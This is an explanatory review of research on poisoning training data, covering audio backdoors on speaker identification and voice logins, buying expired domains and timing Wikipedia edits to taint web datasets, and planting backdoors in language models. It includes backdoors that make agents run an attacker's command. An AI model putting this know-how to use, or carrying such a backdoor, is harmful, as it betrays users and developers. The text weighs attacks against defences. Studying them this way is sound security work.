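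In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) attack speaker identification, which works out who is talking, without adding any sound to the recordings. Their trigger is a filter that delays some frequencies slightly more than others and leaves their loudness almost unchanged. They applied it to 5% of the recordings in two datasets of 251 speakers each and relabeled those recordings as one target speaker. Three networks trained on the poisoned data identified 94.7% to 99.7% of filtered recordings from other people as the target, and their accuracy on unfiltered recordings stayed within 1.6 percentage points of a clean model's.

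The filtered speech sounds much like the original, and a speech recogniser transcribed it about as accurately. The attack also worked in a real room when Xiong and colleagues played filtered recordings from a smartphone to a computer a metre away, with success rates of 96.5% and 99% on two networks and 78% on the third.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) used a snippet of synthetic speech as a trigger to make models classify any utterance as angry. The abstract mentions low poisoning ratios, but the lowest rate they tested was 10%. Their main comparison used 60%, where the attack success rate ranged from 38% to 100% depending on the model and dataset. An attacker who controlled that much of a company's training data would have little need for a subtle method. At poisoning rates up to 60%, accuracy on clean speech fell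 by 2.4 points on average. More worryingly, Huang and colleagues argue that synthetic speech lets one person produce any number of poisoned recordings in any voice. Their experiments don't test this, since they added the synthetic snippet to recordings from existing datasets.

### Sharing someone else's voice login

A voice login checks whether a speaker matches the voice on file for an account. The user registers by recording a few sentences. *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication* (Li, Baird and Lin, 2022) examines an attack that replaces some of these recordings. In its scenario, the attacker has broken into the victim's home network, tricks the victim into registering again and swaps the files on their way to the server. The substituted recordings are ordinary speech without added noise, labeled with the wrong person's name.

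Researchers replaced half of each victim's ten recordings and fine-tuned a well-known speaker recognition model on the altered set. The model then matched both the victim's voice and the attacker's to the victim's account more than 90% of the time. Overall accuracy barely changed, even when one in ten users was a victim. Victims could still log in, so they would have no reason to suspect anything.

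| Study and task | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean speech | Played in a room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues: digits | 0.17% of audio | 86.7% | 98.8% to 97.8% | Yes, the target recording: 73% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues: 35 command words | 0.14% of audio | 73.3% | About 87% after poisoning | Yes, the target recording: 33% |
| Xin and colleagues: ten keywords, natural sounds | 5% | 96% to almost 100% | Down about 2 points at most | Yes, cicadas only: reported as high |
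| Li Xinyuan and colleagues: meaning of commands, car horn | 10% of eligible recordings | 99.8% (average of ten runs: 93.5%) | Within the normal range | No |
| Xiong and colleagues: speaker identification, filter | 5% | 94.7% to 99.7% | Within 1.6 points | Yes: 78% to 99% |
| Huang and colleagues: emotion, synthetic speech | 60% | 38% to 100% | Down 2.4 points on average (at up to 60%) | No |
| Li and colleagues: voice login | Half of each victim's recordings | Over 90% | Almost unchanged | No trigger |

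### How far this carries over to commercial assistants

None of these experiments poisoned a product in use, and most used datasets far smaller and simpler than a commercial assistant's. Some models could only choose among ten keywords, whereas an assistant must transcribe whatever people say. How the amount of poison required grows with the data is also unclear. *VENOMAVE*, an attack without a trigger, by design alters more frames as the number of genuine ones rises, so 0.17% of a million hours would be 1,700 hours of altered audio. The test with twice as much clean data suggests that an attacker may need less, but two trials out of 30 is weak evidence. A trigger that never occurs in ordinary speech has fewer genuine recordings to compete with, like the made-up word in the toy example of the star ratings.

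The researchers also assumed that an attacker has easy access to the training data, and how realistic that is depends on where a company gets its speech recordings. Xin and colleagues and Aghakhani and colleagues both point to crowdsourcing, where a malicious volunteer can upload bad recordings. Common Voice has two other users check recordings, which should stop most false labels, but the *VENOMAVE* listening test suggests that clean-label clips would usually pass.

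A dishonest supplier or employee could change the labels of purchased recordings as well as the audio. This would allow both the easier false-label attacks and the filter attack on speaker identification, which needs relabeled recordings from many people. But a buyer who listened to a random sample might notice the false labels.

Households that talk to a smart speaker have the least control. They can add a noise to their requests, but they don't choose which requests human reviewers transcribe, and their sound has to cross a room before it reaches the training data. Apart from the cicada test, the room experiments played sounds to a model that was already trained. They did not test whether carefully computed noise still works as poison after a loudspeaker and a microphone have distorted it.

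Someone who can play a trigger near a smart speaker can usually play a spoken command instead, without poisoning anything. A backdoor is worth the effort if the sound has to go unnoticed or if the system checks who is speaking. Speaker identification and voice login are therefore the more serious cases, although Xiong and colleagues tested a model that picks one of 251 known speakers rather than a login that accepts or rejects a claimed identity.

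### Defences built for speech

Li Xinyuan and colleagues tried to clean the training data by using an existing classifier to detect the kind of computed noise their attack uses and deleting every recording it flagged. At the 10% level the attack success rate dropped from 99.8% to 1.1%, and at 20% it dropped to 23.7%. A second method, which removed the noise but kept the recordings, left an average success rate of 47% over ten runs at the 10% level, probably because they still contained the horn. The attacker in these tests did not know about either defence and did not try to evade them.

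*SpeechGuard*, a 2024 conference paper by Xin and Lv, describes a system that looks for triggers in requests as they arrive, which also helps a company that bought its model and never saw the training data. The system mixes each recording with many others. The model's answers normally vary widely across these mixtures, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer. If the answers vary too little, the system treats the recording as suspicious and passes it to a second network, which masks the parts of the sound that seem to belong to the trigger.

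Xin and Lv tested a defense that flags suspicious recordings and masks them, using ten keywords and spoken digits, on backdoors that had needed a poisoning rate of only 1%. At a 5% false alarm rate, the defense missed at most 10% of the recordings with triggers. Masking cut the attack success rate from at least 98% to under 10%, and the model then recognized 61% to 95% of the recordings correctly. Accuracy falls on clean recordings masked by mistake, by up to 36 points when the trigger is random noise. Only 5% of them are masked, so the overall loss on clean recordings should be under two points.

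The second network learns from about 100 recordings that the first stage has caught, so it can't help against the first uses of a trigger. It also relies on the trigger occupying different frequencies from the voice. The filter used by Xiong and colleagues changes the timing of the voice's own frequencies, so it would give the mask little to remove, though none of these studies tested the mask against that filter. Xiong and colleagues tried four standard kinds of defence, and none worked. Discarding high frequencies left the attack success rate above 96% and cut normal accuracy to below 14% on two of the three networks. Fine-tuning the model on clean recordings had little effect.

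Li and colleagues built Guardian, a network that checks voice-login accounts for poisoning by comparing each account's recordings with one another. It told poisoned accounts from normal ones about 95% of the time, compared with about 60% for existing methods. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) combined a similar network with a check for a particular backdoor that raises the pitch of the voice and hides a high tone behind it. The combined system caught 93% to 95% of accounts with swapped recordings, and the backdoor still succeeded 4% to 15% of the time. The paper's figure for the backdoor's original success rate, 95% to 100%, comes from the study that introduced the backdoor, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

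False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than missed attacks. In the best test by Mohammadi and colleagues, the system wrongly flagged about 2% of legitimate accounts. They had tampered with one account in ten, but if attackers reached only 100 of a bank's million customers, the system would catch about 95 of those 100 accounts and wrongly flag about 20,000 others. A bank could accept that if a flag only meant asking for a PIN, but not if it meant locking the account.

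## Tampering with web-scraped datasets, 2023 to 2024

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could get poisoned data into a real dataset. The experiments on speech models had skipped this step by starting with poisoned recordings already in the training data. Carlini and colleagues found two cheap ways to poison public datasets built from the web, neither of which required much skill. The final version of the paper appeared at a security conference in 2024.

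### Why a dataset can change after its release

LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, lists the web addresses of more than five billion images, each with a caption. LAION took the captions from the text that web pages attach to images. Developers use the dataset to train models that connect pictures with words. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation downloaded the pictures to measure how well they matched their captions, then discarded them. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the pictures again from the original sites.

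Maintainers publish lists of image links instead of the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. One download of LAION-5B took up 240 terabytes, according to the PyPI documentation for *img2dataset*, the usual program for downloading such datasets. A maintainer who included the images would be distributing billions of photographs that belong to other people.

The content at a dataset's listed links can change after the list is released. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION-5B links tested were dead. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for CC-3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded it again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Most such changes are harmless, such as a site resizing its photos, but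 the developer receives whatever the address returns that day, paired with the old caption.

### Buying the addresses

In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a listed address returns after the dataset's maintainer has looked at it. The simplest way is to buy an expired domain name. Once an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can register it and serve any picture at its old addresses. Criminals already do this to spread malware or take over email accounts tied to the domain. The attacker doesn't need to know when a developer will download the dataset, because the poisoned pictures stay up as long as the attacker keeps the domain.

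Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets. The three oldest pair photographs of faces with names, and the other seven pair images with captions. In May and August 2022 they looked up every listed domain from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable only if a registrar was selling it, rather than a speculator who had already bought it. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy.

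| Dataset and release year | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share $1,000 would buy (at least) | Full downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub, 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face, 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M, 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M, 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
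| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-1B-nolang, 2022 | 1.27 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| LAION-2B-multi, 2022 | 2.27 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2.32 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

The last three rows are the parts of LAION-5B. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released while the researchers were writing their paper, and on its release day an attacker could already have bought lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its data for under $1,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the sites they scraped first had disappeared by then.

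The best-known figure in "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is 40,800 images in LAION-400M at about 0.15 cents each, or 74,700 in COYO-700M at 0.08 cents each. If a domain costs about $10 a year, $60 pays for six, and each would need to have hosted an average of about 6,800 of LAION-400M's images. The attack is so cheap because a few defunct sites had hosted thousands of images each. The cost per image rises once those domains are bought, so spending $1,000 on LAION-400M, 17 times as much, buys control of only about five times as many images.

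### Why 0.01% seemed enough

The figure of 0.01% comes from Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, who attacked CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images. CLIP has two networks. One, $f$, turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other, $g$, does the same for a caption. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs, and for each image $x_j$ with caption $t_j$ it reduces the loss

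$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x_j)\cdot g(t_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(f(x_j)\cdot g(t_k)/\tau\big)}$$

along with a matching loss for each caption. Here $\tau$ is a scaling parameter. The loss is small when an image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with captions such as "a photo of a basketball" and picks the closest.

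An attacker who wants a model to classify one particular picture as a basketball adds copies of it to the training data with many different captions that mention basketball. Training can reduce the loss on these pairs by moving the picture's embedding (the numbers the model uses to represent it) towards the captions' embeddings, or by moving theirs towards the picture's. Because the captions vary, moving the one picture's embedding is easier, as the attacker intends. To plant a backdoor, the attacker instead uses many different pictures and adds the same small patch to each.

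In a dataset of 3 million images, three planted image-caption pairs made the model misclassify the chosen picture 40% of the time. A backdoor attack needed 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, to succeed 50% of the time. Earlier clean-label attacks on ordinary image classifiers had needed to poison about 1% of the training data, a hundred times that share. For CLIP's own training set, 1% would have meant a million or more images, which Carlini and Terzis thought unrealistic.

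The tests didn't show that 0.01% would be enough for any dataset. When Carlini and Terzis planted 15 pictures among 15 million, the same share as three among 3 million, the attack worked only 20% of the time. They had also chosen the caption for each planted picture. Someone who buys a domain can't do that, because the published list fixes the captions.

Carlini and colleagues tested an attack that replaces images but keeps their original captions. For each of ten targets, such as "apple", they searched LAION-400M for images on cheap domains that were available to buy and whose captions already mentioned the target. They then replaced 1,000 of these images with one unrelated picture in their own copy of the dataset. They also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify ten harmless pictures as sexually explicit, this time by replacing images whose captions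 LAION had marked as unsafe. The domains for each set of attacks would have cost less than $1,000.

The researchers trained a single model on all the changes. It misclassified six of the first ten pictures as intended, and the filter blocked nine of the second ten. Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset, a fortieth of what $60 would buy, although a buyer who needs particular captions has fewer domains to choose from. This is good evidence that fixed captions don't stop an attack on a single picture. The researchers did not test a backdoor at this scale, so the claim that 0.01% is enough for one relied on an experiment with a dataset over a hundred times smaller.

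### Who was downloading, and whether anyone had done it

A purchased domain is useful to an attacker only if people are still downloading the dataset. To check whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, the three that had hosted the most images and three at random, and logged requests to them for a year from August 2022. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on that dataset's six domains, including some from each, and at least half of its requests were for listed images.

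By this strict measure, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The count excludes partial downloads, which are common with the largest datasets. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, the slides for a talk on the study, Carlini told anyone who had downloaded one of the datasets in the previous six months that "you have trusted me not to poison you".

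The researchers did not poison anyone's data. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so the standard download tools skipped the image, just as they would have if the domain had stayed expired. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the name to its previous owner, but nobody got in touch.

To find out whether anyone else had already carried out the attack, the researchers also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. A speculator had bought it, and it returned an advertisement for every image request. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed within a year of release. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

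That makes widespread abuse before late 2022 unlikely, but the search could have missed a small attack. The researchers had no original files for LAION-400M, so they compared the images' CLIP representations, but an attacker can alter a picture without changing its representation much. An attacker might also have spread 1,000 pictures over domains outside the sample.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

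In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker changes a publicly editable page shortly before someone copies the site for a dataset, so the attacker doesn't need to own a website. The researchers' main example is Wikipedia, which makes up 1.5% of the Pile, a public text collection for training language models. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and instead publishes a complete copy of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but if a false edit is live when the article is copied, it stays in that snapshot permanently.

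The attacker has to know when the program will reach the article. Copying takes nearly a day, with several programs each working through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the start time, and the speed changes little from one snapshot to the next. The expected time for article $i$ is therefore

$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

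where $t_0$ is when this snapshot starts, $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ is when the previous one started, and $t_{i,\text{prev}}$ is when the program copied the article last time. If it reached the article six hours after the start last time, it should take about six hours again.

Wikipedia doesn't publish when each article was copied into a snapshot, but the edit history narrows down the time. The program must have copied the article after the last edit in the snapshot and before the first edit missing from it. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range further. Most of the researchers' predictions of copying times were right to within about half an hour.

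They then estimated how long a bad edit survives. They searched all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for the comments editors leave when they undo a change, and measured the time between each reversal and the edit before it. About 32% of the reversals took more than an hour.

If the attacker makes each edit at the predicted time plus an adjustment $a$, the share of edits that end up in the snapshot is

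$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(1-p_i(a)\big)\big(1-m_i(a)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of articles, $p_i(a)$ is the chance that an editor undoes the change before the program copies article $i$, and $m_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. Editing earlier raises the first risk, and editing later raises the second. With the best value of $a$, the share is 6.5%. The researchers made cautious assumptions about both risks, so a single edit might do better than this.

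The 6.5% figure means that about one edit in 15 would get into the snapshot if nothing else stopped the attacker, not that somebody could realistically poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. To supply 0.01% of the Pile, an attacker would have to replace about 0.7% of Wikipedia's text. At that success rate, this means rewriting about a tenth of all its articles within a day, and Wikipedia would block the accounts long before that. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would keep the real figure lower, but they still compare 6.5% with the 0.01% from the image experiments. The attack looks far more practical for someone who wants to plant a false claim about one obscure subject, since that takes only a few edits and the attacker can try again at the next snapshot.

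Smaller Wikipedia editions may be easier targets. Of the 35 other languages the researchers analysed, 22 had a higher rate than English, mainly because smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. The median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. The researchers calculated all these rates from past edits and never edited Wikipedia themselves.

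### What can stop the poison on the way

An attacker can learn from a published list which addresses are in a dataset, but not which dataset a company will train on or whether the company will download a fresh copy. Anyone who downloaded the pictures before the domain changed owners has the originals. The companies behind the largest consumer products are harder to target because they do not publish their lists. LAION (2024) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that don't disclose how they assemble their training data.

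Filters also remove many images before training. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced CommonPool, a list of web addresses for 12.8 billion images, tested a filter that keeps only the 30% of images that best match their captions. An unrelated picture captioned "apple" should score badly. However, CommonPool comes with scores that its makers calculated from the original pictures, so a developer who filters on those scores and then downloads the images would let the replacement through. The filter helps only if the developer recalculates the scores after downloading.

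*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a download from DataComp in which 76.1% of the web addresses tried returned an image, but only 39.6% gave a usable one, mostly because the other images were too small. These losses could help an attacker, who can keep a server running and make the pictures large enough to be kept. If an attacker controls 0.01% of the list and all their pictures survive while 60% of the rest drop out, their share of the training data rises to about 0.025%.

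Developers also remove duplicates, which would catch 1,000 identical copies of one picture. Carlini and Terzis argue that changing each copy slightly is enough to get past this step, because it is meant to tidy the data, not to stop attackers.

Searching for the poison directly may work better. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, poisoned images have far fewer close neighbours in a CLIP model's representation than ordinary images do, which makes them stand out. Their method can check a dataset of millions of images in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. It also found an unintentional backdoor in CC-3M that had already passed into a popular open model.

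### What the maintainers did

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets before publishing. Six datasets, the four from LAION and the two Conceptual Captions sets, now come with a hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file does. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the download program, that discards any image that doesn't match its hash. They suggested ways for Wikimedia to change the timing of its snapshots. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the schedule.

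The conference's reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset from the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first posted their paper. They added that maintainers might not insist on the checks because they reject resized images as well as poisoned ones, and only a third of the original images in CC-3M would pass. Hash checking in img2dataset is still off by default, and according to its PyPI page, some rejected images are "actually still good".

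LAION says it calculated hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 because of the study. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in the dataset, and LAION withdrew it. LAION then compared its hashes with lists from child protection organisations to identify and remove 2,236 links without opening them. In August 2024 it released the cleaned dataset, which is still a list of addresses and has 5.5 billion entries.

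Datasets that list only image addresses are less common than in 2022, but maintainers still distribute addresses. CommonPool includes a hash for each image, labelled as a safeguard against data poisoning, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that every user still has to scrape the web to get the pictures. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) instead stores copies of its images, which is possible because they are all in the public domain.

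LAION released a video dataset in August 2026. LAION's *Dataset Versions* offers both a list of 1.3 billion video addresses and a separate set of 55 million clips with the video files included. Of the videos LAION downloaded, 97.1% came from YouTube, whose domain is unlikely to lapse.

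## How much poison a language model needs, and how much reaches it, 2024 to 2026

Experiments in 2025 suggested that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data. Like Carlini and colleagues, most researchers had previously described an attacker's reach as a share. If poisoning a language model took a fixed share, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because they train on the most text. A tenth of a per cent of a trillion words is a billion words, or about 10,000 long novels. Planted documents also have to get into the training data, and developers discard many of the web pages they collect.

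### Poisoning one token in a thousand

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly web text. The attacker supplied 0.1% of the tokens and did not know the model's design or how the developer would fine-tune it. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model in two stages, first on examples of good answers and then with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

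They tried four attacks, each on its own set of models.

| Aim of the attack | Trigger | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeat the prompt, including private instructions | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack did on clean models, above a billion parameters |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
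| Prefer one product to its rival, or state a false fact | No | Favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did |

To detect gibberish automatically, they used a second language model to judge how predictable each answer was. If that model gives the $n$ tokens of an answer the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the answer's perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

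Random characters have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was over 100, which means that a typical token had a probability below 1%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

The gibberish attack worked about as well with 0.01% of the tokens poisoned as with 0.1%, and its effect still clearly persisted after fine-tuning at 0.001%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the other three attacks at these lower rates. They argued that an attacker could poison even 0.1% of the tokens, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their training data and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, ignoring editing bans.

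A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues examined an attacker who spreads false medical claims without a trigger. They generated 150,000 medical articles full of misinformation within 24 hours and planted articles in the Pile, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In one test, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

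The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the poisoned models' scores on standard language tests did not change. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The 4.8% increase is modest, and it comes from prompts designed to draw out harmful completions, so it indicates little about what patients would see from a fine-tuned chatbot.

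### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave evidence against the idea that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly, and it is the source of the 250-document figure reported in the press. Zhang and colleagues had trained all their models on the same amount of text, but Souly and colleagues gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, so the training sets ranged from about 12 billion to 260 billion tokens.

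The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the training text. Each began like a genuine document, then contained the trigger followed by random text, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of planted documents was trained three times, which made 72 models.

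The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. By the end of training, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicated visibly degraded text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If every model had needed the same share of poisoned data, the largest would have needed about 5,400 documents. The backdoor also took hold at a similar stage of training in every model, after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

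Clean text contains no examples of what normally follows the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for any slight dilution of the poison.

The same pattern appeared with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

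It also held in fine-tuning. Using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model, between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. At every size, the attack success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They summarised these runs with a fitted formula,

$$S=\Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $S$ is the attack success rate, $n$ the total number of examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. For an 80% success rate, the formula requires about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 37 in a set of 100,000. The actual runs needed more than that, so the numbers themselves are unreliable, but the formula shows how little the amount of clean data mattered.

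### Larger models and harder behaviours

Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger. They also did not put their pretrained models through realistic later training. The behaviors they tested, producing gibberish and switching languages, are simple to learn.

In a smaller test, they fine-tuned the models that had the German backdoor on German questions answered in English. This brought the attack success rate close to zero for Pythia and below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which needed only about 100 examples. The result is encouraging, but the examples directly opposed the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a developer would not normally know. Continued training on ordinary clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

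Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that makes an assistant run a command to download and run the attacker's program. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then trained them as assistants that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. The attacker poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and none of the later training. This table gives the attack success rate after all training, counting a prompt as a success if the assistant issued the command in at least one of 32 tries.

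| Model size (parameters) | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's own request | Trigger is a rare string in material given to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned assistants almost never issued the command on ordinary prompts, and they did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability. The backdoor was more reliable in larger models, whereas Souly and colleagues had found no difference between sizes.

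A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 planted documents in this experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, on a single 4-billion-parameter model. The assistant then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger. With 50,000 documents, it did so on 0.8%. They attributed the difference to chance, since more poison should not make the attack less effective.

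So the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every backdoor. But these low-rate runs tested only the rare string, which was much less effective than the other trigger even at 0.1%. Nobody has shown how few documents the more effective trigger would need.

### What gets through the pipeline

All these researchers put the poison straight into the training data. An outsider has to get it onto web pages, and then the curation pipeline has to keep it. Carlini and colleagues had found two ways to reach known datasets, expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at something cheaper and much more widespread, which is leaving comments on other people's websites. They call their method HalfLife. It estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set by multiplying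 three probabilities, each calculated only for the pages that passed the previous step:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{extraction keeps them})\times P(\text{page passes the filters})$$

For the first, they searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl collection and found comments on 3.4%. They replaced the comments in saved copies of the pages with their own short questions and answers, averaging about 37 words, and posted nothing on real sites. They then ran the copies through tools that developers use to build Dolma 3, an open training set. The program that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments.

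The filters were much stricter. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained. Together that is 5.5%, so the whole estimate is

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. An attacker who tried pages at random would have to attempt about 190,000 to get 250 into the training set.

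However, an attacker could search Common Crawl, which is public, for pages with comments instead of trying pages at random. If the attacker posted only on those pages, getting 250 comments to survive would take about 6,300 posts, which a spammer's software could easily make.

However, HalfLife counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, though fewer than a quarter of these pages accept a comment without an account. Counting only those that do raises the number of random attempts to about 820,000. Many sites also hold comments for approval or run spam checks, which cannot be detected from saved copies of pages. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on WordPress sites they had set up themselves, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments.

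They compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of the finished dataset. The filters also discard many ordinary pages, so planted comments could make up more than 0.13% of what is left, but only if an attacker commented on every page that has comments.

The wording of a comment seems to matter less than the page it is on. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not significantly more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback about which had passed, but this made little difference. The quality filter scores the page as a whole, so a false comment can pass if it is under a good article. One that did claimed that gravity does not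 exist in Australia. The estimate would be different for a pipeline that treated comments separately from the main text.

Anyone can buy advertising space on thousands of websites, but this does not let them plant text in a language model's training data. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages, and none contained a text advert. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the advert appears only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a program that does run the code. Even with the code running, most adverts arrived in separate frames whose text does not become part of the page, and the little text that did appear was Google's own suggested links or stray code.

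Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test whether poison survives this, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages containing each of Zhang and colleagues' four kinds of attack. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages and repeated prompts in 1.0%. For the attack on safety training, the unsafe text usually survived, but the trigger survived in only 6.7% of pages. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%.

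These results weaken the link between 250 documents and 6,300 comments. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were full of random text, while the comments in HalfLife were a few dozen words of plain English. A site owner would spot a comment full of gibberish more easily, and a rewriting step would almost certainly remove it. The same doubt applies to whole pages of false text, such as those the Poison Fountain campaign wants website owners to feed to AI crawlers.

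### Comments that favour a brand

Brand claims are the poison most likely to reach a model, and many companies have a motive to plant them. Graf and colleagues therefore tested how much such claims change which brand a model favours. For each of three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions and answers favouring the first brand. They inserted 40 of these many times into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

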